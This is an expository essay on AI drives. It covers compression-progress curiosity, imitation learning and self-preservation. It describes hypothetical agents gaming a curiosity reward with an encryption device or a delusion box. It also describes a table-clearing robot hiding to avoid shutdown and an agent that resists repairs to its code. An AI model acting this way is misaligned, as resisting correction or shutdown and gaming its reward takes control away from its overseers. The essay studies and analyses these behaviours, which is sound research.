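Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a stronger version of the objection during the questions after Schmidhuber's 2009 talk. Arbital's article *Unforeseen maximum*, on the difficulty of choosing goals for AI, describes it. The agent builds a device that picks a random secret key, encrypts a long run of ones or zeros with it, and shows the agent the result. This looks like noise, so a million bits of it take a million bits to store. The device then reveals the key, and the agent can shorten its record to "a million zeros, encrypted with this key". The device then picks a new key and starts again.

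Rayhawk's agent comes across one sequence, but an agent with this device can produce an endless supply. Counting losses as well as gains doesn't stop it, because it never has to forget anything and each round brings real compression progress. Its total reward is the sum of its surprises minus the size of its final record. This gets close to the highest total its senses allow, because the device makes nearly every incoming bit surprising at first, then compressible enough that it takes almost no space to store. Art and science can't provide as much reward, because most real observations are partly predictable, which reduces the surprise, and partly random, which leaves bits that no one can remove.

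People enjoy having a pattern hidden from them and then revealed, as in a detective story. The compression progress theory partly explains this enjoyment, but it doesn't explain why people would rather uncover the facts of a murder than a string of a million zeros.

Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber missed this option because people imagining how to achieve a goal tend to think of methods they already like. It also argues that penalising one bad option usually leads the agent to a similar one. For example, if a designer banned encryption, the agent could have a device shuffle the pixels of a picture and then reveal their order.

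Arbital records no reply from Schmidhuber. According to Arbital, he proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI, whereas The New Atlantis describes only a theory of intelligence, art and humour. In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber accepts that the real goal of many intelligent systems is to solve problems set from outside, not just to satisfy curiosity. A robot that also had to clear the table would have some reason to leave the device, but it would still get more compression progress from the device than from a museum.

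Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory suggests how an agent would respond to encryption, though they don't discuss it in their main argument. They define interestingness as expected future compression progress, so that an agent can decide whether something is worth studying before it studies it. They consider a new observation most interesting when adding it to the agent's existing records makes the whole more compressible. A key that turns a million bits of apparent noise into a million zeros fits this description. They also expect a mature agent to learn which kinds of content lead to progress. An agent that learned this accurately would seek out devices that reveal keys, just as the agent in Schmidhuber's world of coloured boxes learned to open the red ones.

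### An endless pattern in the head

An agent might not need a device at all, because it could run Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton made of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell on its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1. These rules can produce moving shapes that interact in complicated ways, and with unlimited space the system can carry out any computation. A curious agent could keep running it for ever, finding more and more complicated patterns and ignoring the rest of the world.

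This case is weaker than the encryption case in one respect, because the agent has no hidden key to discover. It knows the rule and the starting row, so it can already record any later row as "run this rule for n steps". Noticing that a shape moves at a constant speed only helps it compute the row faster. If each halving of the running time counts as one bit, a thousandfold speed-up counts as about 10 bits.

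But Schmidhuber can't rely on this reply without weakening his account of mathematics. He wants curious agents to look for purely mental patterns too, such as number sequences that obey unknown laws. A mathematician who studies prime numbers already knows a short program that lists them all. If she gets a large reward for finding regularities in the primes, an agent should be able to get one for finding regularities in Rule 110.

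Herrmann and Schmidhuber's experiment with Rule 110 bears on how long such an interest would last. They ran about 34 million starting patterns on a ring of 512 cells, for up to 100,000 steps each, and treated the first repeated state as the output. Different starting patterns often led to the same output, so they could check whether a shorter pattern could produce it given more running time. The longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. Similarly, in their theory, the chance of another improvement roughly halves with each extra bit of program length that the agent tries without success.

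An agent that followed this rule would lose interest in any single output once progress on that output stalled, but an agent that simulates the automaton internally can keep producing new outputs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also accept that some systems, such as living things, the weather and Conway's Game of Life (another cellular automaton), may provide almost endless regularities. They expect a long history of progress in such systems to be a good sign of further progress. Their theory therefore doesn't rule out an agent that spends all its time on its automaton.

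### Adding weights, people or a body

Looks's own remedy is to weight compression progress by the importance of the data:

reward = w₁ × (bits saved on the first kind of data) + w₂ × (bits saved on the second kind) + …

Pseudorandom sequences get a weight of 0, while faces and the knowledge in books get positive weights. Looks admits this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical. He suggests that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they come from bodily experience.

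The weights given to compression progress on different subjects are hard to specify. If progress on pictures of faces counts, a device could produce it by encrypting a video of faces and then revealing the key. Much of the theory's explanation of what people find interesting also depends on the weights. Predicting whether a person will prefer gossip or geometry requires knowing that person's weights, and if they can be chosen freely enough, the theory could fit almost any taste.

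Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead treat content as a choice of prior, meaning the agent's initial assumptions about which data it is likely to meet. This can't replace Looks's weights, which determine how much progress is worth, because a prior affects where the agent expects progress, so an agent with a perfect prior would still choose the device.

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* proposes scoring progress on a sealed audit instead. The encrypted zeros would then earn nothing unless they also helped with the audit's test data. In the paper's experiment, a model trained on 24 families of grid puzzles and 8 families of pure noise. It spent 22% of its training on noise with this reward, compared with 50% when the reward was prediction error. Its final accuracy was 0.387 with the audit reward and 0.338 with prediction error, although picking families evenly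 at random gave 0.376. No key could decode the noise, so the experiment doesn't test Yudkowsky's case. The designer would also still be deciding what matters by choosing the test data.

Another repair adds a built-in attraction to people. In humans, this attraction might come from simple brain circuits that respond to faces, eye contact or the sound of speech. Curiosity would then apply to whatever people say and do, and human language is complex enough to keep an agent learning for a very long time. The designer of the table-clearing robot could imitate this with a bonus for watching and listening to people.

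This bonus changes what the robot pays attention to but not the value of each saved bit, so it has to be large enough to compete with a device that offers a million bits at a time. Researchers disagree about whether such an attraction belongs in the minimal set of drives an agent needs. Either way, it is a second principle in addition to compression progress.

Appealing to limits set by the body and the environment is the only way to repair the theory while keeping a single reward. People have to eat and sleep, and they can't decrypt a long sequence in their heads. On this view, a person and a machine could have the same drive but different interests. The important limit is probably on what people can compute, not on how much they can take in. Schmidhuber estimates that half the brain's capacity could store a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits a second, so by his figures a person could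 take in a million bits in about ten seconds.

A machine may have no such limit. Arbital warns that an undesirable option may not show up during development because the agent can't yet carry it out. The robot might seem interested in the flat and its owner until it learned to use her computer. This repair therefore helps explain why people don't build encryption devices for fun, but it gives no assurance that machines won't.

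### Enjoying things at the right pace

Looks's second qualification concerns time. He cites evidence that people and many animals discount future rewards hyperbolically, which roughly means dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t, rather than multiplying it by γᵗ as reinforcement learning usually does. Hyperbolic discounting can make their preferences reverse as a reward gets closer.

Suppose someone reading a detective novel can either skip to the solution and save 6 bits, or read on and save 10 bits one step later. Five steps before the choice, skipping is worth 6/6 = 1 and reading on is worth 10/7 ≈ 1.4, so she plans to read on. At the choice itself, skipping is worth 6 and reading on is worth 10/2 = 5, so she skips. With exponential discounting and γ = 0.9, she would prefer reading on at both times.

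Schmidhuber thinks someone looking at a complex painting should move her attention in whatever order lets her learn new regularities fastest. Looks replies that a person who discounts hyperbolically can't stick to the best order, because she will keep choosing quicker rewards. He suggests people most enjoy works that control the pace for them, even if they get less compression progress in total. A concert does this because the audience can't skip to the end.

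Looks offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment on art. Many people also love novels and paintings, which let them set their own pace. Still, if he is right, a machine with the same compression reward as a person could have different tastes because it discounts the future differently.

### Testing the theory on people

In 2008 Schmidhuber described his evidence about people as largely anecdotal and proposed a controlled test. Participants would try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding they found the task. If he is right, their enjoyment should be greatest when their predictions are improving fastest, and should vanish once the predictions stop improving, whether or not they are perfect.

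The experimental result he cites is Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti's finding that information gain, which they called Bayesian surprise, explained patterns in human visual attention better than some earlier methods. This supports a measure closely related to compression progress, but people also look at things they don't enjoy, such as a spider on the wall.

To test Schmidhuber's theory on music, an experimenter would have to distinguish it from Berlyne's view that people prefer moderate novelty and complexity. Both predict that listeners will avoid tunes that are too simple or too strange, and both can explain why repetition makes a tune boring. The experimenter could ask listeners to guess the next notes each time they hear a tune and to rate how much they like it. The guesses would show how predictable the tune is to each listener and how fast she is learning it. Her enjoyment should depend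 on the tune's predictability if Berlyne is right, and on how fast she is learning it if Schmidhuber is right.

Ten and colleagues separated current performance from recent improvement in their monster game, and their best model of people's choices used both. But choosing which monsters to study is very different from enjoying a song. Jokes would be harder to test, because a listener usually gets the point in a moment and the joke is no longer new on a second hearing.

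## Imitation

A curious robot has to find out for itself that dirty plates go in the kitchen, while a robot that can copy its owner might learn this in one evening. Researchers use "imitation" to mean a training method, a reward or an instrumental motive.

Suppose the person carries plates to the kitchen by way of the hall, a habit from when a cupboard blocked the direct route. Robots could copy this detour for different reasons:

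- A cloned robot takes the detour because behavioural cloning trained its policy to output the actions she took. It gets no reward for resembling her.
- A robot with an imitation reward takes it because its reward rises as its behaviour becomes more like hers.
- A robot whose only reward is for a clear table takes it because her route works. Its motive for copying is instrumental.

The robot with the instrumental motive stops taking the detour when its world model shows that the direct route is now free, while the other two keep taking it. If the designer removes the imitation reward and keeps training, the robot that had this reward will eventually change its route too. This intervention isn't available for the cloned robot, because it has no reward to remove.

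### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning starts from a record of the situations s that a demonstrator was in and the action a that she took in each. Training looks for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to her action. If she left the dining room four times, turning left three times and right once, her turns take 4 bits to record under a policy that gives each direction a probability of one half. They take about 3.2 bits under a policy that gives left 0.75 and right 0.25, the minimum for any policy. A policy that always turns left is worse than either, because it gives her one right turn a probability of zero. Cloning therefore minimises the code length of the demonstrator's actions, which is one reason to ask whether imitation is a form of compression.

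The demonstrations cover only situations the demonstrator got into. A robot that drifts too close to a table leg may never have seen anyone back away from one, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound on this effect that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the robot's policy makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the demonstrator encounters, a task lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The robot's total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT², because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is at most εT, and a mistake can add at most T to the total penalty.

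With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT² is 100. The robot can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual number depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake. A robot that gets every step wrong after its first mistake makes about 37 mistakes on average. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a sequence-prediction problem gives about 29. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the average would be 1.

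Their remedy, DAgger, has the demonstrator correct the robot in the situations it gets itself into:

1. Train a policy on her demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask her what she would have done in each one.
4. Add her answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

The extra cost is then roughly uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately. With u = 1, the example gives 0.01 × 100 = 1. But ε is now the error rate in the situations the robot reaches, which may be harder than the demonstrator's. If the robot can fall down the stairs on its first step, the demonstrator can't undo the mistake, so u is about T and the bound is εT² again.

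### When long tasks are no harder to copy

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning often does better than the T² bound, which researchers long took as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. They count the complete runs in which the robot and the demonstrator ever disagree, rather than the individual wrong steps. The two face the same situations until they first disagree, so the calculation doesn't have to track the unfamiliar situations the robot may reach afterward. If a fraction ρ of runs contains a disagreement, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the robot's average reward is at most Rρ below the demonstrator's.

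A robot that errs independently on 1% of steps disagrees somewhere in 63% of its 100-step runs, so this step alone doesn't help much. The new result is that training on the log-probability sum makes ρ itself shrink as the number of demonstrations, n, grows, however long each one is. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation,

loss ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

|Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the loss below 1% of R, whether each lasts 100 steps or 1,000. If the only reward is 1 for a clear table, R is 1 and length doesn't matter. If the robot can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals T and the loss grows with T, not T².

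The proof assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. It also assumes that the robot uses much the same rule throughout the task, since a separate rule for each step would make |Π| grow with T. If the demonstrator's choices vary and every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T².

Foster and colleagues tested cloning with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, and found that longer tasks did not increase the loss. The loss did increase with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings need a more complex policy.

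Robots have a further difficulty because a joint angle can take any value, so a model can't match it exactly the way it can often pick exactly the right word from a list. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is smooth and the physical system damps small disturbances. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the result for the walking figure.

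No learning procedure can avoid the problem as long as the policy stays this simple and the data stay the same. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies. The robot can commit to several actions at a time, which is called action chunking, or the demonstrator can visit a wider range of situations.

### Resemblance as a reward

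Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned resemblance to a demonstrator into a reward. Their method alternates between two networks:

1. The policy acts, and the program records what it did in each situation.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these records from the demonstrator's. Its output, D(s, a), is the probability it gives to the policy having produced the record.
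3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward −log D(s, a), and the cycle repeats.

The robot earns about 0.2 bits for an action if D, the probability the discriminator assigns to the action being the robot's, is 7/8, and 3 bits if D is 1/8. Once the discriminator can no longer distinguish the robot's actions, D is 1/2 and every action earns 1 bit.

The robot collects this reward in the situations it gets into itself, so it can learn to get back on course without asking the person for corrections. Ho and Ermon compared the method with cloning on nine simulated control tasks. The method nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target.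 The new method also needed about as much practice as training the demonstrator from the true reward, whereas cloning needs none.

An imitation reward can also have side effects that cloning doesn't. The reward −log D is never negative, so a robot could earn more by prolonging a run. If a run ends when the table is clear, a robot that leaves one plate behind and collects 0.2 bits a step may earn more in total than one that finishes as the person does.

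### The reference-model penalty

Developers of language models use a reward for resemblance when they train a model to write answers that score well. The model could drift into strange text that happens to get high scores, so they subtract a penalty for straying from a fixed reference model:

reward for answer x = r(x) − β ln[π(x) / π₀(x)]

r(x) is the score, π(x) the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π₀(x) the probability that the reference model gives it. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 16 times as likely as it was under the reference model costs β × ln 16, or about 2.8β. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reference is usually the model after instruction tuning, though it can be a later checkpoint, and that the aim is to stay close to its style.

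*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows what the ideal result of this training is. The reference model acts as a prior, and the score acts as evidence:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose there are two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, but only the second scores a point. The second answer's probability rises to 0.23 with β = 1 and to 0.86 with β = 0.25. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score.

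Cloning punishes a policy for giving low probability to anything the demonstrator did, so the policy has to cover the demonstrator's whole range of behaviour. The penalty instead punishes a model for writing what the reference model would rarely write, so the model can drop most of the reference model's range and incur only a small penalty. The reference model also serves as the demonstrator, so the trained model resembles people only as far as the reference model does.

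### Pretraining as imitation

That resemblance comes mainly from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text, mostly written by people. Foster and colleagues point out that this uses the same objective as behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one).

When a language model learns to predict text, its demonstrators are the people who wrote that text. To predict it well, the model has to continue a proof as carefully as the writer would, which means making mistakes if the writer was careless. The text doesn't record what the writers saw, wanted or deleted. Like a robot trained by behavioral cloning, the model gets no reward for resembling anyone.

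Developers then often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new or only makes it use what it already learned by imitation.

They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of tries. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. On a single try, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 128 tries, the pretrained model scores about 92% and the trained model only 50%.

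Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the pretrained or fine-tuned models they started from overtook them as the number of tries, k, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. To check for lucky guesses, they read the pretrained model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new solutions, so in their experiments imitation extended a model's range more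 than reinforcement learning did.

Other results limit this conclusion. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the crossover on a set of competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter model but not with a 32-billion-parameter one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when few answers are possible, many tries can produce a correct one by accident. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered pass@32 when applied after supervised fine-tuning but raised it when applied directly to the pretrained model. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information improved at every k tested. Neither of the last two results rules out a crossover at larger k.

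### Building new solutions from old steps

It's hard to tell whether a language model's solution is new, because nobody knows everything in its training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace short strings of letters with single letters. During pretraining, the model saw these rules applied only one at a time, one after another. It then had to reduce a long string to the right letter, and was rewarded only for the final answer. The model couldn't finish the harder problems within the output limit if it applied one rule at a time.

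Given 1,024 tries at each of 80 test problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of them, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries. During training, it first got better at applying single rules, then learned to combine several in one step. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can turn "bae" directly into "a". A 4-billion-parameter language model trained to simplify logic circuits showed a similar effect.

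They also tried a form of self-imitation, in which the model trained on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can include an invalid step that did no harm, and self-imitation copies that step too, much as the cloned robot copies the detour. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures on the same problem, which made invalid steps less likely if they were more common in the failures.

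The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as new. If a solution takes ten steps and a pretrained model gives each a probability of 0.1, the model would find the whole solution about once in ten billion tries. It can produce the solution in principle but not in practice. Reinforcement learning can make such a solution reachable by strengthening the steps on easier problems first, but only if the model sometimes tries those steps.

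Pretraining also seems to affect which problems a model improves on. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that separate reinforcement learning runs tend to produce gains on the same problems. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, so the findings may not hold for larger ones that get far more reinforcement learning.

### Children who copy needless actions

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a tool. The demonstration included some needless actions. When the box was opaque, both groups copied everything. When it was transparent and they could see which actions did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left those out. The children still copied them, which psychologists call over-imitation.

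The chimpanzees behaved like the robot with the instrumental motive. The children might have had the same motive but a mistaken world model. Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil argued for this explanation in 2007. They found that children aged three to five kept copying unnecessary actions even after the experimenters had taught them to recognise such actions and told them not to copy any. They think children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as necessary.

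A 2011 experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank suggests a social motive instead. Preschool children watched one adult open a box with needless actions and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the other handed the child the box. The children copied the needless actions only when the adult who had used them handed it over. If a false belief about how the box works had caused the copying, they should have copied with either adult. The result fits a reward for resembling or pleasing the person in the room, though both motives could operate in different situations.

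### Do newborns imitate?

If newborns copy facial gestures, people may be born with a mechanism for imitation. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported two experiments, one with six babies aged 12 to 17 days and one with twelve aged 16 to 21 days. An adult made a gesture, such as sticking out their tongue or opening their mouth. Observers who didn't know which gesture the baby had seen judged the baby's response from video. The babies made a gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing a different one.

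In a much larger test in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues showed 106 babies eleven models, including facial expressions, hand gestures and moving objects, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing the other models. Babies stick out their tongues at many interesting things, so researchers who test only two or three gestures can mistake this general response for copying.

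Meltzoff and colleagues replied that the procedure had made imitation harder to detect, and argued in 2018 that the same data showed babies copying tongue protrusion. Oostenbroek's group disagreed. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues, including Oostenbroek, pooled 336 results and found a positive average effect, but its size varied by research group. The 2016 study is the better evidence because it had a larger sample and a wider set of controls. Even Meltzoff's reanalysis supports the copying of only one gesture, so the case for a general inborn ability to copy is weak.

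### Do people imitate because they want to?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that human imitation always ultimately comes from reward. In his view, people copy others because they want to, even if they aren't aware of it, whereas pretraining makes a language model imitate without any such desire. The model's prediction of the next word a person would write becomes its output, while someone who can predict the end of a friend's sentence usually lets the friend finish it.

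Byrnes describes two reasons people want to copy others. The first is instrumental, as when someone who wants an apple sees another person take one from a cupboard and then looks there too. The second comes from human social instincts, which he thinks can create new desires as directly as hunger does. Schoolchildren, for example, may take up skateboarding because the children they admire do it. *Rewards for AGI*, an outline for a blog post, also favors reward over reflex as an explanation of social learning, because people can choose whether to follow others. That freedom is evidence against a fixed reflex, but it doesn't prove that a reward is responsible.

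One reply to Byrnes draws on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues in her book *Cognitive Gadgets* that people acquire many of their ways of thinking from their culture. On this view, babies learn that hidden objects still exist by absorbing the idea from people who take it for granted, not because the knowledge brings them a reward, and they might absorb kindness in the same way.

Byrnes doubts the example, because no child has grown up among adults who think hidden objects vanish, and chicks that have never met another animal behave as if hidden objects persist. He also thinks kindness is different, because everyone knows they could be unkind, so people choose whether to be kind in each interaction. The person who raised the objection largely accepted this, but suggested that early imitation might still shape which social desires a child develops.

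Byrnes's distinction between learning and acting answers most of the objection. A child can learn where her father hides the biscuits, and so improve her world model, without any reward for copying him. Whether she then takes one depends on what she wants. Heyes also argues that babies learn how to imitate, partly because adults copy them, which helps them link the sight of an action with the feeling of doing it. This would explain why newborns can't imitate, but not why older children copy some people and not others.

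Unnoticed copying, such as picking up a friend's accent, is harder for Byrnes to explain. He can attribute it to an unconscious want, but if every act of copying counts as evidence of a want, no observation could prove him wrong. A testable version of his claim would predict that people copy more when they like or admire the other person, as the children with the puzzle box seem to have done. A language model that has only been pretrained could reproduce this pattern from text about people, without any reward for resembling anyone. An agent that copies for the reason Byrnes gives would need a reward that depends on both who the demonstrator is and how closely the agent resembles her.

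## Self-preservation

Suppose the person plans to shut the table-clearing robot down at noon, and at five to twelve it rolls into the spare room and stays behind the door. It could do this for several reasons:

- It has an intrinsic reward for survival. The designer's reward function pays it for staying on, or for keeping its battery and motors in good condition.
- It has an instrumental motive. Its only reward is for a clear table, and its world model predicts that the table will stay dirty if the robot is off.
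- It is copying a pattern. A language model controls the robot, and that model learned from human text how people and fictional machines behave when someone threatens to end them.

Some changes to the situation should affect these robots differently:

| Change | Intrinsic reward | Instrumental motive | Copied pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good robot takes over the table | Still hides | Stops hiding | Depends on what characters in similar texts do |
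| The person describes the same shutdown in less dramatic words | No change | No change | May hide less |
| The designer removes the survival reward and keeps training | Gradually stops hiding | No change | No change |

These tests are harder to run than they look. Rewording a test can change both what the robot expects to happen and which stories the situation resembles. A robot can also keep a learned desire after the reason for it is gone, and it can have several of these motives at once.

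### Rewards for a steady body

Psychologists turned away from Clark Hull's theory that all behaviour reduces bodily needs, partly because it couldn't explain curious monkeys. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived part of it in mathematical form. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as glucose level and body temperature, each with a set point. Drive, D, is the distance of the whole list from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive:

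r = D(before) − D(after)

Take a single quantity, energy, with a set point of 100, and let drive be the squared distance from it. An animal at 80 has a drive of 20², or 400. It then eats meals of 10 units each:

| Meal | Energy afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 100 | 300 |
| Second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Third | 110 | 100 | −100 |

The same meal is worth less as the animal fills up, and eventually becomes a punishment. Squaring the distance also makes the animal cautious. At 80, a guaranteed meal of 10 units is worth 300, while an even chance of 20 units or nothing is worth 200 on average.

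Keramati and Gutkin's general formula has two adjustable numbers, n and m:

D = (Σ |set pointᵢ − valueᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Squared distance is the case n = 2, m = 1. It treats every need separately, but an animal with one urgent need usually loses interest in the others. Setting n above m and m above 1 captures this effect. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that removes an energy deficit of 10 is worth 100 to an animal at its ideal temperature, but only about 12 to one whose temperature is 20 units from its set point.

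The theory also gives a reason for discounting. When each step's reward is a fall in drive, the discounted return works out as

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the starting drive, which the agent can't change. Getting the most reward therefore means keeping future drive as low as possible. This fails if γ = 1. The rewards then telescope, as they do for compression progress on a fixed recording, and only the first and last drives matter. A robot at 80 could charge to 90 and then 100, or let its battery fall to 10 and then charge to 100 in one go. Without discounting, each route earns 400. With γ = 0.9, the safe route earns 390 and the dangerous one −410.

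An agent with this reward can learn to act before it has any deficit. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop faded over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, showing that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response. By the same mechanism, the robot could learn to charge at five if dinner always ends at six.

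The simulated agents also avoided fatal extremes without having to experience them. The 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time, and none strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 steps. An agent that wanders a little way out gets a small punishment and tends to turn back. But this only works when danger increases gradually. A robot at the top of a staircase can be destroyed by its next step without getting a small punishment first.

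In animals, reward depends on an estimate of how much a drive has fallen, rather than on the actual fall. Thirsty animals learned to work a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that taste and smell provide the estimate, which would also explain the appeal of saccharine, a sweetener with no calories. Similarly, a robot whose reward depends on a battery gauge could be rewarded for charging that never happened if the gauge is faulty.

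*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later extended the theory to long-term eating patterns, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extended it to the brain's dopamine responses when an animal needs salt. None of this is a reward for being alive. Babies feel hunger and pain long before they have any concept of death, so an adult's wish not to die is probably learned, at least in part. People seem to have evolved rewards for things that usually keep them alive, and to learn the rest of self-preservation.

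### An agent that only wants to survive

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines an agent whose only goal is survival. The agent receives 1 at each step in which its program is identical to the one it started with, and 0 otherwise. It plans to maximize its total over a fixed number of future steps. Like other theoretical agents of this kind, it considers every computable environment it might be in, so nobody could build it.

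Survival here means keeping the same code. If a designer corrects a bug in the program, the agent's reward falls to zero, just as it would if the designer deleted the program. The agent would therefore resist repairs and upgrades, including ones that made it better at surviving.

A self-preserving agent has some reason to explore, because knowing its surroundings helps it avoid danger. But it may permanently stop exploring. Suppose that each time it tries a certain action, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. After this happens enough times, the agent will never try that action again, so it won't discover if the action later becomes safe.

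Ring and Orseau also imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. An ordinary reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. After that, it could lose reward only if someone changed its program. Under simplified conditions, in which the only alternative program earns nothing, the ideal reward-seeker then behaves exactly like the survival agent, even though it isn't rewarded for surviving.

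A knowledge-seeking agent gets no benefit from the box, because made-up observations teach it nothing about the world. It still protects itself, but only so that it can keep learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best design for a general-purpose AI. They present most of these results as arguments rather than formal proofs.

### When an ideal agent would rather stop

Whether a reward-seeking agent tries to survive can depend on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that no further observation will come. They proved that an agent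 of this kind treats death exactly as it would treat a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

The effect is easy to calculate. Give an agent the same reward at every step, with γ = 0.9:

| Outcome | +1 per step | −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Continue for ever | 10 | −10 |
| Stop after ten steps | 6.5 | −6.5 |
| Stop now | 0 | 0 |

An agent that gets positive rewards avoids dying, because each extra step adds to its total. If the rewards are negative, it ends itself as soon as it can. Subtracting 2 from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because all its options get worse by the same amount. Here, it turns +1 into −1 but leaves the reward for being dead at 0. If the designer also subtracted 2 from that reward, stopping now would be worth −20 and the agent would keep going.

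This can matter in ordinary engineering, where designers often give an agent a small penalty per time step to make it hurry. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 per time step, needs 30 steps to clear the table and earns 1 for finishing. Without discounting, its total reward for doing the job is −2. It does better by rolling down the stairs on the first time step, which gives a total of −0.1. The imitation reward that is never negative had the opposite side effect, since it gave the robot a reason to prolong a run.

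Another difficulty for an agent that has to learn its risks is that it can't learn from its own death. Suppose the robot thinks a ledge is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of a fatal fall at each crossing. After 20 safe crossings, it puts the probability that the ledge is dangerous at only about 11%. Every robot that survives 20 crossings gets this answer, even if the ledge is dangerous. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually takes, goes to zero in the long run. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

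"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests that negative rewards could act as a tripwire, causing an AI system to shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so. The paper calls this proposal tentative and acknowledges that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk. The mathematics does not ensure that the agent would end itself in a way that is harmless to other people.

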